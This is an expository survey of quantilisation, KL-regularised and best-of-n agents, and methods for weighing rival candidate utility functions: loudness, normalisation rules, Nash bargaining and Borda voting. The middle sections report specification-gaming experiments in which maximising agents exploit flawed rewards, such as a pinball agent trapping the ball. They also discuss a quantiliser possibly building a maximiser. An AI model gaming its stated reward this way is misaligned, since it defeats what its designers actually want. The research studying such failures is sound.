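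With equal credences in A and B, the average utility $\bar U$ ranks Action 3 first, Action 1 second and Action 2 last. At $q=0.1$, the quantiliser keeps all 0.02 of Action 3's trusted probability, plus 0.08 of Action 1's 0.49. It divides these amounts by 0.1, so it takes Action 3 with probability 0.2 and Action 1 with probability 0.8.

At $q=1$ the agent follows the trusted policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it takes the best-ranked action that the trusted policy ever takes. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every utility leaves a quantiliser's behaviour unchanged, whereas it would make a KL-regularised agent with the same β bolder. (The ranking still depends on how the candidates were scaled before the agent averaged them.)

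### The limit on hidden costs

Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the cost of an action that the estimated utility leaves out, such as the damage from a market crash. Write $Q_q$ for the quantiliser's policy. The quantiliser keeps at most $\pi_0(a)$ of each action's probability and divides it by $q$, so

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_q(a)&\le \pi_0(a)/q,\\
Q_q(a)\,c(a)&\le \pi_0(a)\,c(a)/q,\\
\mathbb E_{Q_q}[c]&\le \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c]/q.
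\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires $c$ to be non-negative, and the third sums the second over all actions. According to MIRI, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted policy, and one with $q=0.01$ at most 100 times. If trusted traders cause a crash one time in a million, the quantiliser with $q=0.01$ causes one at most one time in ten thousand.

The proof gives the same limit whatever the cost is and however likely the agent thinks it is. The cost might come from a fact about markets that nobody foresaw, or from something the designers care about but forgot to mention.

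Taylor also showed that a quantiliser is the best policy for someone who knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the trusted policy $\pi_0$. Suppose a policy $\pi$ raises the probability of action $a$ by a factor of $t$, more than it raises any other action's. If the hidden cost falls entirely on $a$, it can be as high as $k/\pi_0(a)$ there, which gives $\pi$ an average cost of $tk$. No permitted cost is worse, so the worst case for any policy is $k$ times its largest ratio. If the designers cap this ratio at $1/q$, the policy with the highest estimated utility is the quantiliser, which raises the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by the full $1/q$ until they sum to 1.

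The KL-regularised agent at β = 0.1 takes Action 3 about 5.9 times as often as the trusted policy does, so it has the same limit on hidden costs as a quantiliser with $q=0.17$. Its average utility is 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the quantiliser, because the quantiliser never takes Action 2.

### What happens if A or B is right

The table shows how the quantiliser does in the running example at four values of $q$:

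| $q$ | Probability of Action 3 | Expected utility if A is right | Expected utility if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted policy) | 0.02 | 0.743 | 0.265 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.880 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.360 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

If A is right, then at $q=0.51$ the agent never takes Action 2, rarely takes Action 3 and gets nearly 0.9, which is what it would get if it had known from the start that A was right. It does better than the trusted policy as long as $q$ is above about 0.064.

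If B is right, the same caution forgoes most of the available utility. At $q=0.51$ the agent does slightly worse than the trusted policy, because it has given up Action 2 for Action 1, which B ranks lower. At $q=0.1$ it gets 0.36 out of a possible 1.0. Like the KL penalty, the quantiliser favours whichever candidate the trusted policy already serves.

### When actions can be better than they look

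The optimality result assumes that the estimate never leaves out anything good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. In the paper's model, true utility is the stated reward plus a hidden reward, and the trusted policy comes from human demonstrations. The hidden reward is assumed to average at least $-k$ under the demonstrations, on the reasoning that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still demonstrate it properly.

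If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily negative but never positive, Taylor's result applies, and the quantiliser's true utility is at least its expected stated reward minus $k/q$. If hidden benefits are possible but have a known limit, this guarantee is weaker, but the quantiliser is still optimal. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, Carey proves that either maximising the stated reward or copying the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only copying gives any guarantee.

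Hidden benefits are a problem because they can mask hidden harms in the average. Suppose 5 percent of trusted contractors' jobs involve a dangerous shortcut worth −10 unrecorded points, and another 5 percent include a careful inspection worth +10. The unrecorded points average zero across all jobs. A quantiliser that samples from the fastest 10 percent of jobs ($q=0.1$) may keep all the shortcuts and none of the inspections, and so lose an average of 5 points per job.

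This limits how useful quantilisation is to an agent that is unsure of its designers' values. People plausibly do many useful things without listing them as goals. For a narrow task, designers may be able to rule out large unlisted benefits, but an agent with wide responsibilities could have good or bad effects far beyond anything they wrote down.

### Deriving the fraction from a measured error

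Critics object that $q$ is an arbitrary number. It need not be if the designers can estimate the average hidden cost $k$. The guarantee is then

$$\mathbb E_{Q_q}[\bar U]-k/q,$$

and they can choose the $q$ that makes it largest. In the running example the answer is $q=0.02$ if $k$ is below 0.003, $q=0.51$ if $k$ is between 0.003 and 0.054, and $q=1$ above that.

If A is right, the average utility overrates only Action 3, by 0.30, so $k=0.02\times0.30=0.006$ and the designers should choose 0.51. If B is right, it overrates the two common actions, by 0.35 and 0.15, so $k$ is 0.245 and the agent should follow the trusted policy. Designers who can't tell which candidate is right must allow for the larger $k$, so their agent doesn't optimise at all.

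So far the prior over utility functions has mattered only through its average, because Taylor's quantiliser ranks actions by a single estimate. The proposal to measure the proxy's error on trusted behaviour, and then guard against the worst case, can use the rest of the prior too. The agent holds a fixed density $\phi(v\mid a)$, which describes how plausible it finds each utility $v$ for action $a$. The designers also have a limit $L$ on how badly this density misjudges the true utility $U^*$ under trusted behaviour:

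$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[-\ln\phi(U^*(a)\mid a)\big]\le L.$$

This is the logarithmic loss that Grünwald and Dawid's forecaster incurs, averaged over trusted actions. A log density can be positive, so let $M$ be the log of the highest density that $\phi$ assigns anywhere. Adding $M$ makes the loss non-negative, and it can then play the part of the hidden cost. For any policy $\pi$ that raises no action's probability by more than $1/q$,

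$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[-\ln\phi(U^*(a)\mid a)\big]+M\le\frac{L+M}{q}.$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over all utility functions that satisfy this limit. A policy that strongly favours some action loosens the limit, which lowers its worst-case expected utility, and this effect determines $q$.

The limit is easiest to read when $\phi$ is a normal curve around $\bar U(a)$ with the same width for every action. The loss is then proportional to the squared error. If the squared error averages at most $s^2$ under the trusted policy, it averages at most $s^2/q$ under the new one. The average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, so the agent is sure of at least

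$$\mathbb E_{Q_q}[\bar U]-\frac{s}{\sqrt q}.$$

In the running example, the average utility lies halfway between A and B, so the errors are equally large whichever is right, and $s\approx0.27$. The guarantee is 0.23 at $q=1$, 0.18 at $q=0.51$ and below zero at $q=0.1$, so the agent again follows the trusted policy. It would choose $q=0.51$ only if $s$ were below about 0.13, and would always take Action 3 only if $s$ were below about 0.025.

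When the density is wider for some actions than for others, the best policy may skip actions with a high but very uncertain estimate, in which case it is no longer a quantiliser. Uncertainty itself then makes the agent more careful, which doesn't happen with plain averaging or the ordinary KL penalty.

The argument assumes that there is a true utility function, with values between 0 and 1, and that the agent faces the same kinds of situation that the designers tested. The designers calculate $L$ by comparing $\phi$ with correct scores for a sample of trusted actions, so they must also be able to recognise a good result, even if they couldn't write down what makes it good.

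The inequality follows from the same three-line derivation as the cost limit, so it needs no experiment. The claims about what the resulting policies look like rest on toy calculations. These used an invented density for each action and an invented error limit more than ten times the real error, then found the policy with a rough numerical search. The proposal did not settle how to find such a policy quickly enough for a language model.

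### Best-of-n sampling

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, suggests drawing a number of actions and choosing one at random from the best few percent. This approximates a quantiliser if the draws come from the trusted policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which is simpler, draws $n$ actions and takes the one with the highest score.

Best-of-$n$ can choose an action $a$ only if $a$ is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n\pi_0(a)$. It therefore raises the average hidden cost by a factor of at most $n$, the same limit as for a quantiliser with $q=1/n$. In the running example with $n=10$, best-of-$n$ takes Action 3 in 18 percent of cases and gets 0.81 if A is right and 0.35 if B is right. The quantiliser at $q=0.1$ gets 0.80 and 0.36.

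They differ in how they use that allowance. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models, proves the well-known fact that when scores are continuous, the rank of a random draw among all the responses the original model might give is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if every draw does, which has probability $u^n$. The probability ratio at rank $u$ is the derivative, $nu^{n-1}$, which reaches $n$ only at the top rank, $u = 1$.

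Best-of-10 thus has a 35 percent chance of choosing an action outside the top tenth, and its average rank is 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantiliser. But it stays closer to the trusted policy on average, with a KL divergence of 1.40 instead of 2.30. For a designer worried about a single catastrophic action, the quantiliser is the better choice because it has a higher average rank for the same worst case.

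Both methods need about $1/q$ draws, which is too many if $q$ is one in a million. The alternative is to train a policy that behaves like a quantiliser. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests rewarding the policy for its average score minus a Rényi divergence from the trusted policy. Rényi divergences are a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order 1, the measure is the KL divergence. As the order grows without limit, it becomes the log of the largest ratio of the trained policy's probability for an action to the trusted policy's, and a quantiliser restricts this ratio. In practice the designers would estimate the ratio from a sample, which may well miss the action where it is largest. In a newsletter discussion, an author at Forethought, a research organisation, still called training quantilisers an open problem.

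### Tests in small worlds

The main experiments, from 2017 and 2019, used grid worlds and simple games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that see a reward in each state they visit, but in a few states that reward differs from the true one.

Their theory explains why a prior may not help. Suppose that ten states show rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and that at most two are corrupt. All ten rewards may be accurate, or the true rewards of the states showing 0.1 and 1.0 may be swapped. The agent sees the same numbers either way, so a Bayesian agent that settles on the state showing 1.0 in the first case also does so in the second, where it gets 0.9 less reward per step than the best policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that tries to infer the true reward can do as badly as one that assumes every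 observed reward is accurate.

An agent that settles on a random state from the top half of the list gets 0.80 on average in the first case and 0.62 in the second. It loses 0.20 when the rewards are accurate and gains 0.52 when some are corrupt. This works because most of the high rewards are accurate, and it would fail if most were corrupt.

The researchers tested this in a grid world with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. They compared a quantiliser with an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each move by trial and error, and with a softmax agent, which randomises in favour of moves that look better. The Q-learning agent got stuck on the corrupt tile, and the softmax agent favoured it too, while the quantiliser often settled on a goal tile. A quantiliser that chose evenly among the tiles that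 look good would do better with more goal tiles, averaging 0.45 with one, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four.

Carey used human demonstrations and three harder tasks. In each, the stated reward differed from the score that really counted:

| Task | Stated reward | What really counted | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
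| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | More than 3,700 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to copy the demonstrations with the highest stated reward, with $q$ as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the stated reward.

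The maximising agents all exploited the flaw. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than the copying network, but larger fractions brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying.

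These results differed from what the theory predicted. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because its hidden reward could never be positive. One reason for the mismatch may be that the theorem covers an exact quantiliser, whereas these networks learned from a limited sample; the top tenth of 380 pinball games is only 38. The tests are good evidence that staying near human behaviour prevents some crude exploits, but much weaker evidence that quantilising is better than copying, which is the comparison that matters for a designer who already has demonstrations.

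### Rare plans and long sequences

Another objection is that a small $q$ may allow too much selection. Choosing from the best fraction $q$ of strategies takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of information, which is about 10 bits for the best one in a thousand and 20 for the best one in a million. If strategies drawn from the trusted policy are put in a fixed random list, one from the best fraction $q$ will probably appear within the first few times $1/q$ entries, so its position can be written in slightly more than $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A quantiliser is therefore roughly as capable as a perfect maximiser limited to sending a message of that length. Critics argue that if 20 bits are enough to describe a harmful plan, quantilising with a $q$ of one in a million does not make the maximiser safe.

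The reply is that the bits pick from a list of things trusted people might do. If harmful plans have a total probability of one in a million under $\pi_0$, a quantiliser with $q=0.001$ chooses one at most one time in a thousand. But this protection disappears once $q$ is as small as the probability of the harmful plans, which matters most for ambitious tasks. If the people being imitated would also have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a working cure for a disease, the agent needs a $q$ of about that size to find it, and the limit no longer excludes the harmful plans.

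The agent might also build a maximiser to do its task, since this is often effective. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely do this if the trusted policy rarely does. That answer depends on how often the people whose behaviour defines $\pi_0$ delegate tasks to maximisers.

Long sequences of actions also weaken the limit. An agent that quantilises each step separately can make a whole sequence of $T$ steps up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. At $q=0.1$, the agent in the running example takes Action 3 three times in a row with probability 0.008, against 0.000008 for the trusted policy, a thousandfold increase. The tenfold limit on each step therefore gives little protection if Action 3 is harmless once or twice but disastrous three times in a row. But if the cost of each step doesn't depend on the other steps, the total cost rises by at most a factor of $1/q$.

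Choosing whole plans restores the original limit but leaves much less room for improvement at each step. A quantiliser that chooses ten-step plans with $q=0.1$ has about as much freedom as one that chooses every step separately with $q=0.79$. Listing and ranking all the plans is also usually impractical. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, made the problem easier by assuming a form of independence between the costs at different times. The agent can then plan with a penalty added to its reward and choose each action from its current state alone. An algorithm can find the policy in polynomial time, so the planning is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

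Another approach has the agent quantilise over short stretches, each time aiming for a position its user would judge good. In chess, the agent would look for a few moves leading to a position that the user likes but would have needed luck to reach. Repeating this could produce much better play than the user's own, though worse than that of an unrestricted program. One critic replied that chess programs are now so much stronger than people that when both rate a move highly, people often like it for the wrong reasons. The unforeseen effects of such moves usually help the user in chess, because the program is also built to win, but they may not help if an agent has misunderstood its designers.

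## Whether different candidate values share a common scale

The three-action example has so far assumed that a point of utility under A is worth as much as a point under B. When an agent is unsure of facts, the possible outcomes usually share a scale. A gambler playing roulette, for example, can count every result in dollars. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suggest that the lack of such a scale between moral theories is perhaps the most important difference between moral and factual uncertainty. Rival hypotheses about what designers value also lack a shared scale.

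### Turning doubt about values into doubt about the world

The single prior over possible worlds that Fallenstein and Stiennon use lets an agent treat both kinds of doubt alike. Let $i(\omega)$ be the correct candidate in world $\omega$. The agent chooses a strategy $s$, which may begin with questions to a human and continue in a way that depends on the answers. If $o(\omega,s)$ is the outcome, the agent maximises

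$$\sum_\omega \Pr(\omega)\,U_{i(\omega)}\big(o(\omega,s)\big).$$

The contractor with the footbridge faces four such worlds, because the bank may be firm or weak and the owner may or may not want a bridge. The plan "test the bank, and build if it holds" has an outcome in each.

However, the formula requires the contractor to compare the benefit of a bridge to an owner who wants one with its harm to an owner who doesn't. Fallenstein and Stiennon mention an AI that is unsure whether it should maximise paperclips or staples. Such an AI could know everything about factories and still not know how many extra staples, in the case where staples matter, would make up for one lost paperclip in the case where paperclips matter. Each candidate utility function ranks every gamble over outcomes, but none of those rankings determines how large a gain under one candidate is relative to a gain under another.

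### Loudness

Doubling every utility under A changes none of the preferences that A represents. But at equal credences, it raises the average utility of Action 1 from 0.55 to 1.00, Action 2 from 0.45 to 0.75, and Action 3 from 0.70 to 0.90, so the agent switches from Action 3 to Action 1. Any multiplier on A above 1.6 causes this switch.

Fallenstein and Stiennon isolate what matters for the decision. Let $m_i$ be the lowest utility under candidate $i$ and $s_i$ the gap between its highest and lowest, and let $V_i=(U_i-m_i)/s_i$ be the same candidate rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

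$$\sum_i p_iU_i=\sum_i p_is_iV_i+\sum_i p_im_i.$$

The last sum is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it. Credence and scale appear in the rest only as the product $p_is_i$. Dividing these products by their total gives each candidate's loudness:

$$L_i=\frac{p_is_i}{\sum_j p_js_j}.$$

In the running example, A's utilities span 0.5 and B's span 0.8, so at equal credences A's loudness is 5/13 and B's is 8/13. The agent would make the same choices if both candidates' utilities were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and its credences were 5/13 in A and 8/13 in B. The two candidates are equally loud when the credence in A is 8/13, which is why Action 1 overtakes Action 3 at that point.

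The candidates' loudnesses add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they aren't degrees of belief. Suppose the contractor thinks the bank is firm with probability 0.8 if the owner wants a bridge and 0.4 if not, because owners rarely want bridges on soft ground. With even credences about the owner's wishes, the bank is firm with probability 0.6. If the contractor rescales the first candidate to make it three times as loud as the second, then mistakes loudness for credence, the probability rises to 0.7 without any new evidence about the bank. Rescaling a candidate doesn't change the conditional probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4. Its effect on loudness also persists as the contractor learns, because new evidence multiplies a candidate's loudness and credence by the same factor and doesn't change its scale.

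Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that designers might as well choose the loudnesses directly, despite the objection that credences mean something on their own and so should be chosen before the scales. People have intuitions about how likely a hypothesis is, but it is much less clear that they have intuitions about how strong its preferences are compared with those of another hypothesis. The problem is worse when an AI is learning what some other agent wants, because a utility function is then only a way to describe that agent's choices, and nothing in the choices could show that its preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

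### Even credences on different scales

A maximum-entropy prior gives A and B a credence of one half each, which settles nothing until someone also chooses a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale of each candidate. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several rules of this kind. Each picks a statistic and makes it equal for all candidates. With equal credences, and with each action counting equally in the statistics, the rules have these effects:

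| Rule | What it makes equal | Weight of a point of A, in points of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.00 | Action 3 |
| Mean-min | Gap between mean and lowest utility | 1.29 | Action 3 |
| Range | Gap between highest and lowest utility | 1.60 | Tie between Actions 1 and 3 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 1.73 | Action 1 |
| Max-mean | Gap between highest and mean utility | 1.88 | Action 1 |

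Scaling both candidates to run from 0 to 1 gives the three actions averages of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.50. Setting each candidate's mean to zero and equalising the variances gives 0.23, −0.36 and 0.13. The agent's credences and the two sets of preferences are the same in every row.

Giving every candidate utility function equal loudness, rather than equal credence, still requires choosing how to compare their scales. Loudness as defined above compares ranges, so equalizing it amounts to using the range rule. A definition based on variance would give different numbers.

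### What each method needs

Maximising the average needs the relative scales of the candidates and nothing more. Other methods need different information:

| Method | Relative scales | Common unit | Comparable zero points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising the average | Yes | No | No |
| KL regularisation of the average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantilising by the average | Yes | No | No |
| Maximising the worst candidate | Yes | No | Yes |

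A KL penalty needs the unit because doubling every utility has the same effect as halving β. The definition of loudness divides the utilities by 0.65, which doesn't affect an averaging agent. But a KL-regularised agent with β kept at 0.1 would behave as it would with the original utilities and β = 0.065. It would then get 0.73 if A is right, slightly less than the trusted policy. A loudness prior is therefore enough for an averaging agent, but it doesn't provide the unit that a KL-regularised agent needs.

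A quantiliser doesn't need a unit of utility, but its ranking of actions depends on the relative scales of the candidate utility functions. Equalising their variances ranks Action 1 first. Action 1 then makes up the entire top tenth of trusted behaviour, so the quantiliser with $q=0.1$ always takes it, instead of taking Action 3 a fifth of the time.

An agent that maximises utility under the worst candidate has to compare utility levels under A with utility levels under B. It takes Action 3 with the original numbers and Action 1 when utilities are measured relative to the trusted policy. If both candidates run from 0 to 1, the worst-case utilities of the three actions are 0, 0.125 and 0, so the agent takes Action 2. The deflated reward that Hahami and colleagues derive also requires comparable levels, because its deduction for an action grows with the gap between the action's utilities under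 A and B, and adding a constant to one candidate changes every such gap.

### Judging strength directly

People often compare how much something matters on different moral views without using a formula. It makes sense to say that breaking a deathbed promise is more serious on one view than on another. Fallenstein and Stiennon report that William MacAskill argues such intuitions give real grounds for comparison in many cases. For example, two views might agree about people but disagree about whether animals matter. The natural scale holds the value of a person fixed, so more is at stake on the view that includes animals.

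When an agent can compare stakes across candidate utility functions, it can take into account how much is at stake under each one. The averaging rule is also best suited to this case. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends that rule for moral theories with the qualification "when it is possible to do so".

Two natural ways of comparing values across views can favor different choices. In a case adapted from Kaczmarek and colleagues, rescuers can save either 10 giraffes or 20 canaries. They give equal credence to two views. On the first, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on the second it counts a quarter as much. If a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views, saving the canaries has the higher average value, 12.5 against 10. If a canary's life is worth 1 on both views instead, a giraffe's life is worth 4 on the second, and saving the giraffes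 has the higher average value, 25 against 20.

Some pairs of theories have no obvious common scale. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing and average utilitarianism by the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider treating them as agreeing about worlds with one person. The stakes in a world of billions are then far larger on the total view than on the average view, so the total view determines nearly every choice even if the agent thinks it much less likely. If the two views instead agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average view dominates.

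Direct comparison also lets improbable candidates dominate an agent's decisions. Suppose one view permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If saving a life has the same value on this view as on ordinary utilitarianism, a credence of one in a million in the view gives a lie an expected harm equal to losing $10^{94}$ lives. An agent that averages across the candidates by credence would therefore never lie, no matter who might die as a result.

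### Giving candidates an equal say

Normalisation rules limit how much can be at stake under any candidate utility function. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these rules by a principle of "equal say", under which candidates with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

They argue that the range rule violates the principle. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a view that forbids all lying. On the second view, nearly every option is either permitted or forbidden, so the range rule stretches the gap between those two classes to cover the whole scale. A single lie becomes as bad on that view as ten billion lives of agony are on the other. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if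 her credence in the absolute ban were 0.000001 percent.

Mean-min and max-mean fail in another way, because they treat mirror images differently. One candidate may rate most options as good and a few as terrible, while another rates most as poor and a few as wonderful. Mean-min favours the second and max-mean the first. The running example has a mild version of this. B has one outstanding action, so mean-min gives it more weight than max-mean does, and the two rules choose different actions. (Max-mean does have one attraction for an agent unsure of its objective, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, touches on. The gap it equalises is what an agent that would otherwise act at random gains by learning the candidate.)

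Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for variance. The first treats a candidate's utilities for $n$ options, $u_1,\dots,u_n$, as a point in space. A candidate that gives every option the same utility $c$ has no influence on any decision, so the distance from the nearest such candidate can serve as a measure of influence. The squared distance is

$$\sum_{j=1}^n(u_j-c)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c$ is the mean of the utilities. It then equals $n$ times the variance, so equal distance means equal variance. This assumes ordinary straight-line distance. Taking the largest single difference as the distance gives the range rule, and adding up absolute differences gives a rule based on the average distance from the median. With three equally weighted actions that last rule always agrees with the range rule, so it produces the same tie.

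The second argument is based on voting power, meaning how much better the agent's choice becomes by a candidate's standards when that candidate gets a tiny amount of extra credence. If the agent's other credences could have taken any values, the chance that the extra credence reverses a choice between options $a$ and $b$ is proportional to $|U(a)-U(b)|$. The candidate's gain from the reversal is also $|U(a)-U(b)|$, so its expected gain is proportional to the squared difference. The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance of $U$. Counting only the chance of a reversal would lead to the average absolute difference instead. The authors tentatively prefer variance because they think it follows from the most natural version of each argument.

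The main drawback of the variance rule is that its result depends on how much weight each option gets. The calculation above weighted the three actions equally. If each action is instead weighted by how often the trusted policy takes it, a point of A is worth only 0.74 points of B, and the agent goes back to Action 3. B rates the two common actions almost alike, so its utilities vary little under these weights and the rule scales them up. Removing an option can also change the result. Without Action 2, which the averaging agent never takes on any of these scales, the rule gives a tie between the other two actions.

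Rescaling the candidates separately for each decision can also produce cycles. Suppose three candidates have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks option Z above Y above X, the second X above Z above Y, and the third Y above X above Z. When only two options are available, any statistical rule for rescaling gives every candidate the same difference in utility between them, so each candidate in effect casts one vote, weighted by its credence. The agent then chooses Y over X and Z over Y, each with 70 percent of the credence in favor, and X over Z with 60 percent.

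Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would rather set the scales once, using all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely the agent initially thinks each one is. They admit that a decision maker will often have very little idea where an option falls in this distribution, but accept this because they want a standard of correct choice, not a procedure anyone could follow. An AI system's designers need a procedure, so they would have to approximate the distribution, and the approximation could change the decision, as the trusted policy's weights did.

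Another objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if a candidate implies that little is at stake, the agent should accept that implication. Equalising the variance makes a person's life worth less on the view that animals matter too than on the view that only people matter, simply because the first view assigns value to more things.

### Bargaining between candidates

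Nick Bostrom and others have suggested an alternative in which moral theories send imaginary delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the idea precise with the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. Let $EU_i(\pi)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$ under candidate $i$, and let $d_i$ be what that candidate would get if the delegates failed to agree. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

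$$\prod_i\big(EU_i(\pi)-d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

among those that give no candidate less than $d_i$. Multiplying candidate $i$ by $k$ multiplies the product by $k^{p_i}$ for every policy, and adding a constant to the candidate raises $EU_i$ and $d_i$ equally. Neither changes the decision, so bargaining needs no common scale.

Everything then depends on the disagreement point $d$. The delegates are only a metaphor, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft considers several options, including the lowest utility available under each candidate and an outside default such as doing nothing. The running example shows how much the choice matters at equal credences:

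| Disagreement point | Probability of Action 1 | Probability of Action 3 | Expected utility if A is right | Expected utility if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utilities (0.4 and 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Trusted policy (0.743 and 0.265) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

With the trusted policy as the default, the agent does better than that policy whichever candidate is right. Its behaviour nearly matches the quantiliser's at $q=0.1$, but only by a coincidence of the numbers. Bargaining from a trusted default can never score worse than the default on any listed candidate, which neither the KL penalty nor quantilisation guarantees. However, this guarantee doesn't extend to unlisted candidates, and bargaining preserves any advantage the trusted policy already gives one listed candidate over the others.

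Bargaining can also ignore how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two candidates disagree about two options, bargaining from the lowest utilities picks each candidate's favourite with probability equal to the agent's credence in that candidate. An agent with 90 percent credence that eating meat is slightly better than abstaining, and 10 percent credence that it is gravely wrong, would eat meat with probability 0.9 however grave the wrong.

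The result also depends on which decisions the delegates settle together. Suppose one candidate could gain 10 from the first of two decisions and 1 from the second, while the other could gain 1 and then 10. At equal credences, settling the decisions separately amounts to tossing a coin for each, so each candidate's expected gain is 5.5. If the delegates bargain over both decisions at once, each concedes the one that matters less to its candidate, and both candidates gain 10. To get this benefit throughout its life, an agent would need to foresee its later decisions.

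Kaczmarek and colleagues favour bargaining because it explains why many donors split their money between causes in proportion to their credences. Simple splitting works badly when the causes work against each other. A donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that opposes them might fund both a fertility programme and a contraception programme, whose effects cancel. On both views, bed nets against malaria would be better, and delegates who could bargain would agree to fund them. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in a draft, tentatively rank bargaining below at least one version of averaging, though they concede that the comparison is not clear-cut.

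If each designer wrote a candidate, some could gain by misstating their values when the candidates were combined through bargaining. An agent reasoning alone does not have this problem. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the Nash solution is one way of normalising the candidates jointly, and any efficient normalisation is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one candidate dictate the outcome. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that an agent unsure of its objective may be able to find out which candidate is right, whereas a society with conflicting interests has no such answer to find.

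### Votes and rankings

Some candidates rank the options without measuring the differences between them. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) argues that the right decision method depends on whether moral theories supply bare rankings, measurable differences, or differences that are comparable across theories. For bare rankings, MacAskill has proposed the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. The agent weights each candidate's points by its credence in that candidate and adds them up.

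A and B rank the three actions in opposite orders, so at equal credences each action scores 1. If Action 3 is divided into two versions, and both candidates slightly prefer the first, that version scores 2 and wins. Dividing Action 1 in the same way makes Action 1 win. Tarsney (2019) raises two main objections to the rule. One is that its result depends on how the options are divided. The other is that the rule seems to rely on the measurements it was meant to avoid, because equal steps between ranks are themselves a utility scale. Abbas's maximum-entropy rule assigns this same scale when an analyst knows only a ranking. Tarsney instead suggests a rule based on which options defeat which others in pairwise contests.

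Developers can end up using something like a Borda vote without choosing to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how data for training language models can combine the judgements of people with different preferences, or labels based on different criteria, without recording which was which. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, connects the Borda count with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. These choices show which response a person preferred but not by how much, so developers who pool them adopt a common scale, even if they never discussed one.

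### Leaving some comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that normalised sums and parliaments all still contain some version of the exchange-rate problem, and that high-stakes systems should not have a single utility function. The argument draws on results in population ethics, where several plausible principles together require a cycle in which one state of the world is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and so on back to the first, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles.

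One of Eckersley's alternatives is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes incomparable. To avoid a cycle, it must leave at least two of the cycle's pairs incomparable. If only one pair were incomparable, the other comparisons would imply a ranking of that pair by transitivity.

The other alternative is an uncertain ordering, which gives each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of $n+1$ comparisons, at least one must have a probability of violation of $1/(n+1)$ or more. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With a cycle of four comparisons, some principle has at least a 25 percent chance of being violated, however the agent distributes its credence.

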